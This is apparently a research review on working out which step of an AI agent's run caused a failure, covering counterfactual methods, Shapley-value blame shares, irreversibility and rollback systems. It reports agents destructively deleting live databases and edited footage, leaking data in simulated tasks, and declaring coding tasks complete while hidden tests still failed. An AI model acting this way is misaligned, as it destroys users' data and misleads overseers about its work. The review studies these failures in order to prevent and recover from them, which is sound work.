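Someone investigating a deleted database may find probabilities over other runs insufficient and want to know whether this run, with the same random draws, would have deleted it even if the suspected step had been different.

Lewis considers a similar demand. Suppose an effect had an 88 percent chance of happening with its cause and would have had a 3 percent chance without it. An objector might say that without the cause, the effect either definitely would have happened or definitely wouldn't have, even if we can't tell which. Lewis replies that if the chance is genuine, no fact determines which. He accepts the objection if the chance is "counterfeit", meaning that details too small to discover had already determined the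 result.

By this standard, much of an agent's randomness is only apparent, because software calculates its random numbers from a seed. Shah observes that a local model that handles one request at a time produces the same output on every run if the seed is fixed. A researcher could therefore change one step, reuse the same random numbers, and see what the agent does.

The answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose an agent can search, edit or test, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The software gives each option a share of the interval from 0 to 1 and draws 0.70, which falls in the range for editing (0.50 to 0.75). If an earlier step had been different, the probabilities would have been 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and 0.70 would have fallen in the range for testing, which starts at 0.625. Half of the numbers that originally led to editing would now lead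 to testing.

However, if the software had listed testing before editing, every number that originally led to editing would still lead to it. The order of the list doesn't affect any of the agent's probabilities, but it changes what this run "would have done".

Oberst and Sontag's *Gumbel-max* model, from 2019, removes the dependence on order. Each option i receives its own random number g_i from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and the software chooses the option with the largest value of

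log p_i + g_i,

where p_i is the option's probability. This selects each option exactly as often as p_i requires. To find out what a recorded run would have done, a researcher draws random numbers that are consistent with the choices it made, changes one step, and lets the agent choose again with the same numbers. Later work applied the same idea to the tokens that a language model generates.

The model has an appealing property. Suppose that option i won in the original run, and option j wins after the change, when the probabilities are p′. Then

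log p_i + g_i ≥ log p_j + g_j, and log p′_j + g_j ≥ log p′_i + g_i.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the random numbers and gives p′_j / p′_i ≥ p_j / p_i. The choice can therefore switch only to an option that has become more likely relative to the original one. In the example, the odds between editing and testing stay the same and searching becomes less likely relative to editing, so the agent would still edit.

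This property is reasonable, but no experiment can test it. Restarting an agent repeatedly shows how often each ending follows the original step and how often it follows the replacement. It can't show how one run would have ended under both steps with the same random draws, and many different pairings of endings would produce the same frequencies.

We can calculate how much this matters. If the risk is x after the original step and y after the replacement, the share of bad runs that would have ended badly anyway lies between max(0, x + y − 1)/x and min(x, y)/x. For step 4 in the database example, with the correct conclusion as the replacement, the results are:

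| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after the false conclusion (x) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Risk after the correct conclusion (y) | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Lowest possible share of bad runs lost anyway | 0% | 0% |
| Share if the two endings are independent | 2% | 32% |
| Highest possible share | 3% | 57% |

On curve A, the correct conclusion would have prevented failure in at least 97 percent of the bad runs, whatever we assume about luck. On curve B, it would have prevented failure in between 43 and 100 percent of them, and more restarts can't narrow that range. The assumption about luck therefore matters least when the risk jumps sharply at one step, as on curve A, where the answer is already clear from the ordinary risk curve.

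Shah mentions sharing random numbers between runs as a way to isolate the effect of one step, but leaves it for later because it is hard to do once the texts diverge. In long runs, the text after a change soon differs in length from the original, so a random number that determined an ordinary word in the original may determine part of a command in the new run.

### A relative answer can still be useful

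Hitchcock argues that there is no objectively correct alternative to compare a cause with. If a golfer slices the ball and gets a hole-in-one, the slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging, but not compared with hitting the ball squarely. Both claims are true once the alternative is specified.

The right comparison for an agent depends on what someone can change. A supervisor who can only send the agent back needs to know what a new random choice would achieve. An engineer who can train the agent to reach the correct conclusion needs to know the risk after that conclusion. A safety system that can stop the run could do so at any step before the deletion, so what matters is when the risk becomes high enough to justify stopping. Shah's software can make several of these comparisons because it can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's history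 or switch to another model.

Shen and colleagues likewise deliberately make their measure relative to one policy and one step limit, because a system that controls a particular agent needs to identify where that agent lost the task. For curve A, a complete claim is that redrawing step 4, with the same policy and the remaining steps, lowers the risk of losing the database from 0.80 to 0.10. This claim is precise and testable, and doesn't require step 4 to be the only cause. We need a threshold only to turn such measurements into a yes-or-no verdict.

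Liability is harder to settle this way. Hitchcock describes a pregnant woman exposed to a chemical that raises the probability of a birth defect that can also occur without it. If the defect occurs, American law assumes there is a fact about whether the chemical caused it. Hitchcock suggests that this assumption may be mistaken if the process truly involves chance. The same problem would arise for a company seeking compensation for a database lost on curve B. Restarts could show how much the false conclusion raised the risk, but not whether this database would have survived without it.

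## How should responsibility be divided among the steps?

When several steps contributed to a bad outcome, an investigator can give each a share of the responsibility instead of naming one. The main rules for dividing it give different results even for a run of two steps, because they compare that run with different alternative runs. They also measure only how much a step contributed, not whether the agent was at fault. The evidence on these rules comes from simulations and failed tasks. Only the research on human accidents concerns real harm.

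Suppose an agent makes two decisions before it deletes a folder. At step 1 it decides whether the folder is still in use, and gets this wrong 30 percent of the time. At step 2 it decides whether to check for a backup, and skips the check 30 percent of the time, whatever happened at step 1. The company loses data only if both steps go wrong, so the starting risk is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In this run both went wrong, so the risk rose from 0.09 to 1, leaving a rise of 0.91 to divide between the two steps.

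| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in risk | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Redraw one step, keep the other mistake | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraw one step, with the other also left to chance | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Shares by rise in risk

Shen and colleagues define a step's *responsibility share* as its rise in risk divided by the total rise. In the example, the risk goes from 0.09 to 0.30 and then to 1, so step 1 gets 23 percent and step 2 gets 77 percent. The shares always add up to 100 percent, and a step that lowered the risk gets a negative share. For the deleted database, the rounded shares are:

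| Step | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the disks | 0% | 11% |
| 2. Reads a folder listing | 2% | 13% |
| 3. Reads a configuration file | −2% | 13% |
| 4. Concludes that the folder is stale | 78% | 13% |
| 5. Writes a deletion script | 6% | 13% |
| 6. Skips the backup check | 6% | 13% |
| 7. Does a dry run | 6% | 11% |
| 8. Deletes the folder | 6% | 11% |

These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the agent in the two-step example had skipped the backup check first and misjudged the folder second, the skipped check would get 23 percent instead of 77. The later mistake gets the larger share because it makes the loss certain, but it can do that only because the earlier mistake has already happened.

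Measuring each rise in risk as a factor would solve the problem here, since each mistake multiplies the risk by 3.3. It would not help if either mistake alone were enough to lose the data. Whichever mistake came first would then raise the risk from 0.51 to 1, and the other would get no share of the responsibility.

### Redrawing one step at a time

An investigator could instead redraw one step and keep the mistake at the other. Redrawing either step lowers the risk from 1 to 0.30, so each step's share is 0.70, and the two shares add up to 1.40, more than the whole rise of 0.91. If the investigator keeps one mistake and leaves the other step to chance, the risk rises only from 0.09 to 0.30. Each step's share is then 0.21, and more than half of the rise is assigned to neither step.

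Both errors grow as mistakes become rarer. If each step goes wrong 1 percent of the time, the first method gives each step 0.99 and the second gives each about 0.01. Shah describes the two errors as counting a joint cause twice and missing it altogether. Redrawing a step and letting the agent continue freely, as in the search for the commitment point, also counts the joint cause twice, with effects of 0.91 and 0.70.

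Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found the same problem when they divided blame among agents. Four simulated agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path, and always chose the upper one. One rule set each agent's blame equal to the improvement it could have made by changing only its own behaviour. When the group needed just one agent on the lower path, each agent was blamed for the entire shortfall, so the total blame was four times the shortfall. When the group needed two, no agent could improve the result alone, so none was blamed.

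### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, avoids both errors by averaging over all the orders in which the steps can be fixed at their recorded actions. In each order, every step is left to chance at first, and the steps are then fixed one at a time. A step's share is the average rise in risk when it is fixed.

Let v(S) be the chance of the bad outcome when a researcher keeps the recorded actions in the set S and redraws the rest. For n steps, the share of step i is

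φ_i = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of steps in S. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before i. With two steps, there are only two orders:

| Order of fixing | Rise from fixing step 1 | Rise from fixing step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, then step 2 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
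| Step 2, then step 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The first row is the ordinary risk curve, which uses only the order in which the steps happened.

Shah tested the calculation on an artificial run of this kind, with a third step that had no influence. The software estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909 against an exact total of 0.91. The estimate therefore works when the steps are independent and the right answer is known, but these conditions rarely hold together in real runs.

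The Shapley value has strong mathematical support. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and each share depends only on what the contributor adds to each set of other contributors and never falls when those additions grow. But Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can distribute all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents who make no difference, and also guarantee that an agent never gets more blame for improving its behaviour.

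The Shapley value does not meet the last of these conditions. In one simulation, an agent that could override another agent's moves did not get the least blame when it predicted the other agent correctly. The researchers propose a rule that meets a weaker form of the condition but assigns less blame in total. They warn that assigning too little blame can also do harm if agents face no penalty for bad behaviour. This matters most if developers use the shares of blame to train agents.

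The amount of computation is another obstacle. Eight steps have 256 possible sets, and 75 steps have about 4 × 10²². Shah therefore samples orders of the steps at random. Even so, sampling 50 orders of a 75-step run, with eight continuations for each set, would take about 30,000 continuations, roughly 90 times as many as Shen and colleagues used for an average risk curve.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by having a language model trace which agents' contributions supported each part of a final answer, then calculating Shapley values from that trace. For three agents answering medical questions, this took 86 percent fewer model calls than rerunning every combination and ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81). However, the method relies on a model's reading of the transcript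 instead of measurement. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu also found that, in other workflows, an agent could contribute little to the answer and still do great damage when it failed.

### Runs the agent would never produce

The main weakness of the Shapley value is that it can depend on impossible runs. To calculate v for step 2 alone, a researcher must redraw step 1 and keep step 2 as it was. This is harmless in the example because the two steps are independent. But a real agent that discovers a folder is in use would normally abandon the deletion. If the researcher keeps the recorded deletion command anyway, the result is a run in which the agent discovers that the folder is in use and then deletes it.

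Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how this can mislead. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. A leading definition of causation counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it.

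In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) build a similar condition into the Shapley value. They keep a recorded action only if the agent is in the same state as in the original run, and otherwise let the agent choose again. They tested this in small simulated worlds, where an agent can easily return to an earlier state.

Redrawing a language-model agent's step almost always changes the wording of the transcript. If every change of wording counts as a new state, the researcher has to redraw everything after that step. The Shapley value then divides each rise in risk equally among all the steps up to and including the one where it occurs. In the two-step example, step 1 gets its own rise of 0.21 plus half of the later rise of 0.70, for a total of 0.56, and step 2 gets the remaining 0.35. On curve A, listing the disks and drawing the false conclusion each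 get 23 percent. To avoid this equal division, a researcher would have to decide when two differently worded transcripts describe the same situation.

Another option is to measure how much of an effect depends on later choices. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. The paper attributed 45.6 percent of the override's effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4 percent to the change in the patient's condition.

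### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a different question: how close was this step to being critical? They define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is critical, so each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6. At 1001–0, the degree is 1/501. At 6–5, every vote for the winner is already critical and has a degree of 1.

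In the two-step example, correcting either mistake would have saved the data, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees need not add up to a fixed total.

As an example of many small contributions, suppose that an agent deletes a database if it misreads more than half of the files it consults, and that it misreads all of them.

| Files misread | Enough for the deletion | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each misreading | Shapley share of each |
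|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 51 | 49 | 1/50 | 1/100 |

The degree shrinks because there were more misreadings than the deletion required. If all 100 had been necessary, each would have a degree of 1. To apply the definition, one therefore has to know exactly how the outcome depends on the steps, which a risk curve does not show.

The degree also doesn't depend on how many ways a cause could have mattered. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 together are responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

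Another problem is that persistence can lower an agent's degree of responsibility. In another example from Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2022 paper, an assassin who poisons a victim's water has a degree of 1. If the assassin would have tried again after holding back the first time, the degree falls to 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes to the assassin's actions. Similarly, an agent that was bound to delete the database eventually would be less responsible for deleting it at step 8. The researchers correct this by not counting the extra changes to the same agent's actions. That restores the agent's full responsibility but does not divide it among the agent's steps.

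### Causal share and fault

A step can contribute a great deal without being a mistake, as the harmless search in the Matplotlib run did.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient through an unknown side effect may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but deserve no blame. If only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. This notion of blame leaves out intentions and available alternatives, which matter for moral judgement.

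In the two-step example, suppose a company document wrongly described the folder as unused. The agent's conclusion at step 1 was then reasonable, but skipping the backup check was still a lapse. The two steps nevertheless have equal Shapley values.

Causal shares can also understate the role of a bad habit, because they measure how much a choice differed from the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent skips the backup check 90 percent of the time instead of 30, the Shapley value of skipping it falls from 0.455 to 0.065, because redrawing the step usually produces another skip.

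Each step's share of responsibility reflects fault more closely when the agent is compared with a better one. If the comparison is with a careful agent that never makes either mistake, each step gets half of the responsibility, however often the real agent skips the check. Li and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters in a game where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 13 steps of a successful run get similar credit when the agent is compared with one that acts at random. The steps after the door get almost none if the comparison agent already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls.

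Choosing what to compare a step with is partly choosing a standard for how the agent should have acted. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition of causation that takes account of what is normal, because normality affects which events people call causes. For an agent, the standard could be its instructions or what a competent engineer would do, and restarting the agent cannot reveal either.

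### Accidents without a root cause

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the earliest decisive error as the root cause, as does most research on failure attribution. It assigns no responsibility to errors that the agents later repaired. In the two-step example, correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss, so this rule gives all the responsibility to step 1 only because it came first.

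Many safety researchers reject the search for a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook argues that complex systems have so many defences that an accident requires several small failures, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Cook therefore says it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, and that doing so reflects a social need to blame someone or something. *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the same view to software outages and suggests that engineers' discomfort with discussing mistakes encourages them to settle for a simple cause.

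*The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites an analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006 in which investigators attributed 96 percent largely to the flight crew, and 81 percent to people alone. The paper argues that such investigations stop too early. For example, when an airliner in Taipei tried to take off from a closed runway, a critical taxiway light had burnt out. Taiwan was also outside the United Nations system that sets rules for airport lighting, for reasons that go back to the Chinese civil war.

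This criticism shows that all the rules above are incomplete when an investigator applies them only to an agent's steps. In the database example, the agent had permission to delete live data throughout the run. Because that permission was constant, it gets no share of the rise on either curve, although removing it would have prevented the deletion. Even the cliff on curve A shows only that one step mattered more than the other steps.

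One objection to spreading responsibility widely is that it can leave nothing to fix. An airport can replace a light, for example, but it has no way to change the history of Taiwan and China. Dekker and colleagues acknowledge that organisations need something to "fix", and see this as one reason organisations prefer simple accounts.

The objection is weaker when every cause was necessary, because removing any one of them would have prevented the harm. In the two-step example, a compulsory backup check would reduce the risk from 0.09 to zero, even though skipping the check carries only half of the responsibility. To choose a repair, an engineer needs to know how much it would lower the risk in future runs and what it would cost, not each step's share of the responsibility in one past run.

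The objection is stronger when there were more causes than the harm required. If an agent misread 100 files and 51 misreadings would have been enough to cause a deletion, correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. The engineer then has to look for something the misreadings have in common, such as an outdated index, or block the deletion itself.

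## Is it the agent or the world that makes an outcome irreversible?

A risk close to 1 can mean that the agent is set on a harmful course but a different choice would still avert the harm (*commitment*), or that the world has reached a state that no available action can repair (*lock-in*). A supervisor can stop or redirect a committed agent, but can only limit the damage after lock-in.

In most of the failed runs that researchers have examined, the agent appears to have committed to a failing course of action. Nearly all of these runs were failed tasks in which someone could have restored the files, so they provide little evidence of how often real harm is permanent. Only one study below deals with harm, and the data leaks it covers were simulated.

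### Why a risk curve cannot tell them apart

R_t is the risk when the same agent continues from the prefix, and R*_t is the lowest risk that any available course of action could achieve from there. R*_t is never higher than R_t, because the agent's own policy is one of the available courses. Under commitment, R_t is near 1 but R*_t is much lower. Under lock-in, both are 1.

On curve A in the database example, the database is still intact after the dry run at step 7, and ending the run would keep it safe. After the deletion, everything depends on whether a backup exists. If the bad outcome is permanent loss of the data, the situations compare as follows:

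| State of the run | Risk if the same agent continues | Lowest achievable risk | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deletion (after step 7) | 0.95 | 0 | commitment |
| After the deletion, with a complete backup | near 1 | near 0 | commitment |
| After the deletion, without a backup | 1 | 1 | lock-in |

Even if a backup exists, the agent's risk is still near 1 because it believes the folder was a stale copy and has no reason to restore it. The agent skipped the backup check at step 6, so the transcript doesn't show whether the loss is permanent.

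Real cases can fall between the last two rows. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. The time available for recovery also matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent erased months of work on a finished season. Even if the raw footage survived, editors might not be able to repeat that work before the broadcast date. Lock-in therefore depends on who can act, with what tools, and by when.

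Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, has a similar concept. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a *dead-end state* as one from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment follows. A patient who is almost sure to die under one doctor's usual decisions is not in a dead end if another treatment would work.

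*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that a method that relies on the risk under an agent's own policy can mistake safe states for dead ends, because that risk is never lower than the risk under the best policy. The point of no return on a risk curve has the same weakness, because Shen and colleagues define it for one agent with one step limit.

Choosing a penalty for dead ends is also difficult. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers a planning program that incurs a fixed penalty for reaching one. A state with a small chance of escape can then have a higher expected cost than a dead end, because attempting to escape adds its own cost. An infinite penalty doesn't help if every plan might reach a dead end, because all plans then have infinite expected cost and the program can't compare them.

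### Testing for lock-in

To find out whether an outcome is still avoidable, a researcher can keep the prefix and change how the run continues. There are three ways to do this:

- *Use a stronger agent.* A more capable model takes over the same files and history.
- *Correct the context.* The original agent continues from the same files, but without the false belief in its history.
- *Force the best available action.* The researcher cancels the deletion or restores the backup, and then lets the agent continue.

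If the risk clearly drops in any of these cases, the problem was commitment. If it stays near 1 in all of them, lock-in is more likely but not certain, because a better rescue attempt might still work. To establish lock-in, an investigator also needs facts about the world, such as an inventory showing that no other copy of the data exists.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a failed rescue can be misleading. They collected 165 modified code repositories in which an agent had declared its task complete although hidden tests still failed. They gave five other models the original request and the modified files, without the earlier transcript or any sign that the attempt had failed. One of these models, GLM-5.3-Flash, completed 15 percent of the tasks when it started from the modified files and 69 percent when it started from the original files.

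The earlier changes were fully reversible, because an agent could have discarded them and started again from the original code, but none did. A researcher using GLM-5.3-Flash as the rescuer would see about 85 percent of attempts fail and might conclude that most of the damage was permanent. Forcing the model to discard the changes first should restore its 69 percent chance of success, except for the effect of having fewer steps left.

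In 59 to 88 percent of the failed attempts, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. When the same models started from the original files, they passed most of those tests. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the earlier work, ran the project's own tests, and submitted after 43 steps without changing a file. A new agent can therefore adopt an earlier agent's mistaken approach from the files alone.

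The transcript can also pass on a mistake. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model took over a weaker model's run along with its full transcript. The stronger model recovered only 47 percent of the quality gap in a pair of Claude models and 36 percent in a pair of GPT models. The stronger models did better without the transcript.

The best model for a new task is not always the best at recovery. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash did 18 percentage points better than Qwen-3.8-Flash when starting from the original files, but 15 points worse when starting from the modified ones. *Recovery-Bench*, which starts agents from the environments and histories of failed runs, found that GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on fresh tasks but much better at recovery. Letta (2025), a company that develops agent software, attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both damage in the environment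 and errors in the history.

*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and resumes from the same live environment with no history, a summary, or a summary plus the full list of actions. Doing this with failed runs would show how much of the risk comes from the agent's history and how much comes from the state of the environment.

Shen and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In 30 of their failed coding runs, they found a point, on average step 7, where restarting looked better than continuing. They made 240 fresh attempts, each limited to the steps the original run had left. Of these, 39 percent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing. The agent had likely edited little by step 7, so most of the difference probably comes from the assumptions in its context. The true difference may be smaller, because the researchers chose points where the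 estimated value of continuing was low.

A step limit can also cause lock-in, because a run with too few steps left for the repair will fail whatever the agent does. Raising the limit would make success possible again.

### What an agent can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's situation into what it believes and the state of the world. Its beliefs are stored in the text it has read and written, so software can always restore an earlier version by cutting off the later part. The world is different, because some actions leave effects that nobody can remove. They sort actions into four classes:

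| Class | Effect on the world | Examples from the paper | Steps in the database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | none | reading a file, querying a database | 1, 2, 3 and 7 |
| Reversible | can be undone exactly | creating a file | 5 (writes the script) |
| Compensable | can be offset but not undone | sending an email, booking a ticket | 8, if the backup is slightly out of date |
| Irreversible | has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | settling a payment, deleting unique data without a backup | 8, if there is no backup |

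("Idempotent" usually describes an action that has the same effect whether it happens once or twice. Here it means an action that changes nothing.)

The same delete command can exactly undo a file's creation or irreversibly destroy the only copy of someone's data. A safety system that classifies commands by name alone would miss this difference.

The table omits step 4, where the agent concludes that the folder is stale, because that step changes only the agent's beliefs. On curve A, this step adds far more risk than the deletion, so the largest rise in risk can come several steps before anything irreversible happens. Similarly, in real coding runs, the decisive step usually came no later than the first edit.

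Zhai and colleagues designed their classes for users who change their instructions during a run. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, a better model cannot undo a compensable action without some penalty, or an irreversible one at all. They write that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Developers can help by adding undo functions to tools or postponing irreversible steps.

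An agent often doesn't need to start over when its instructions change. In simulated planning and publishing tasks, Zhai and colleagues returned the agent to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instructions. The results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for a full restart, but the agent discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions instead of 11.4.

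### The renamed account

The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows why we should consider an agent's beliefs separately from the state of the world. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside its own records.

Neither the renaming nor the mistaken message made the failure irreversible, because an administrator can change a name back and a sender can send a correction. For most of the 81 turns it spent waiting, the agent could probably still have looked up the real Alex Turner and asked again. It kept waiting because it believed it had already asked, despite evidence to the contrary in two of the transcript's observations.

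Restoring only the agent's memory would have removed the false belief but left the account renamed. The agent would then have been using an account called Alex Turner with no record of why, which could easily have led to a new mistake. A proper recovery would also have changed the name back and sent the colleague a correction.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop, so the researchers expected the restored agents to repeat it, but they did not test this. An agent that acts at random might choose a better plan on a second attempt.

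### Systems that restore earlier states

Several systems from 2026 let agents return to an earlier point in a run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together before each decision. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note to the context.

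They tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and removed one part at a time:

| What the system did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Let the agent carry on without rewinding | 62% |
| Restored files and context, kept the note | 88% |
| Restored only the context, kept the note | 44% |
| Restored only the files, kept the note | 66% |
| Restored files and context, without the note | 51% |

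Restoring the context without the files did worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent's history no longer matched the files it had changed, the same mismatch as with the renamed account. Restoring everything without the note also did worse, since the agent could repeat its mistake.

Zhuang and colleagues also ran something close to the test for lock-in. They took 50 runs that had ended after repeated failures and continued each one twice from the same files and context, once with the ability to rewind and once without. Agents completed 30 percent of the tasks when they could rewind and 8 percent when they couldn't. The 70 percent that failed even with rewinding may still have been recoverable, because every task had a known solution from its original state.

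Saved copies can make an otherwise irreversible mistake recoverable. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images without altering six deliberately malformed test files. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that could not rewind to a saved copy later created new malformed files, but it failed the task because they did not match the originals. With rewinding, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step, which recovered the original files and kept its repairs, and then completed the task.

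In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found that restoring the world to an earlier state and remembering the failure work best together. On simulated science experiments, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9 percent of the time with neither, 69.4 percent with only restoration, 70.5 percent with only the remembered lessons, and 76.8 percent with the complete system, which used both.

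These systems can restore only what they control. *AgentRewind* restores files in the agent's workspace, but it can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service. Restoring a state can also cause new harm. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, warn that an agent may repeat an operation by retrying a call that had already taken effect, and Wang and colleagues cite cases where restored agents could issue the same payment twice. The most recent saved state may also contain work that has already failed a check, so recovery software needs to determine whether a state is fit to resume from, as well as whether it can be restored.

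### Points of no return in simulated data leaks

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied runs in which every step looks safe but the sequence ends in a violation. For example, an agent may read customer records for a report and then email the raw data to a team. They collected 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks with Claude Sonnet.

After every step, each run received one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depended on the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. For example, a run was rated mild if the agent had read sensitive data, and violated if it then made an irreversible network transmission.

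They modelled the levels as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. Across all tasks, a run at the mild level had a 74 percent chance of staying there at the next step, a 13 percent chance of becoming elevated and a 13 percent chance of going straight to violated. Applying the transition probabilities for all levels five times gives the chance of a violation within five steps. They defined a point of no return as a level where this chance exceeds 85 percent.

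| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that communication tasks have sharp points of no return, while technical tasks have none. But all 100 communication runs ended in a violation, so the risk was already close to 100 percent at the start. If the runs were independent, the starting risk was above 97 percent, with 95 percent confidence. All the steps together could then have added at most 3 percentage points, so no single step can have decided the outcome. As with doomed coding tasks, the combination of agent and task explains the result.

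The reported jump at the mild level shows that a violation is near, not that one has become more likely to happen eventually. Even if a violation was certain from the start, the chance of it happening within five steps would rise as it approached.

Some of these violations may also result from how the software labelled them. It recorded that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but it could not check the email's contents. An agent that removed all the private details could still count as having leaked them. If a task requires an agent to read sensitive records and email a summary, it may be impossible to complete without a recorded violation.

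The paper's broader result, that every unsupervised agent eventually commits a violation, follows from the model's design. The levels can rise but never fall, and each has some chance of leading to a higher one. At the critical level, for instance, a run has a 7 percent chance of a violation at each step, so its chance of avoiding one approaches zero as it continues. In the data, 171 of the 357 runs finished without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents normally finish their tasks and stop, so they base their predictions on a limited number of steps.

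Their points of no return are also evidence of commitment rather than lock-in. Until the agent sends the email, a supervisor can hold it for review or remove the agent's network access. The researchers rely on this possibility when they propose a monitor that warns of violations in advance. It flagged 36 of 38 violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation. They evaluated it on recorded runs, so they could not measure how many violations an intervention would have prevented.

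## Can a reader of the transcript find the step, and does acting there help?

People and language models who read the transcript of a failed run rarely name the step where the risk rose most. If the agent restarts at the step a language model names, its estimated chance of success falls slightly. Replacing one bad action with a better one works more often, but it requires knowing what the agent should have done. The evidence covers failed tasks, not harm, although one study simulates a shop in which agents issue wrong refunds.

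### How benchmarks label a step

A failure attribution benchmark tests whether a model, given a failed run, picks the step labelled as the cause of the failure. In Who&When (2025), human annotators labelled the steps, and early models rarely matched their labels. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran the original prompting methods with GPT-4o, the model picked the labelled step in 5 to 14 percent of runs by hand-built agent systems and 15 to 22 percent of runs by automatically generated ones.

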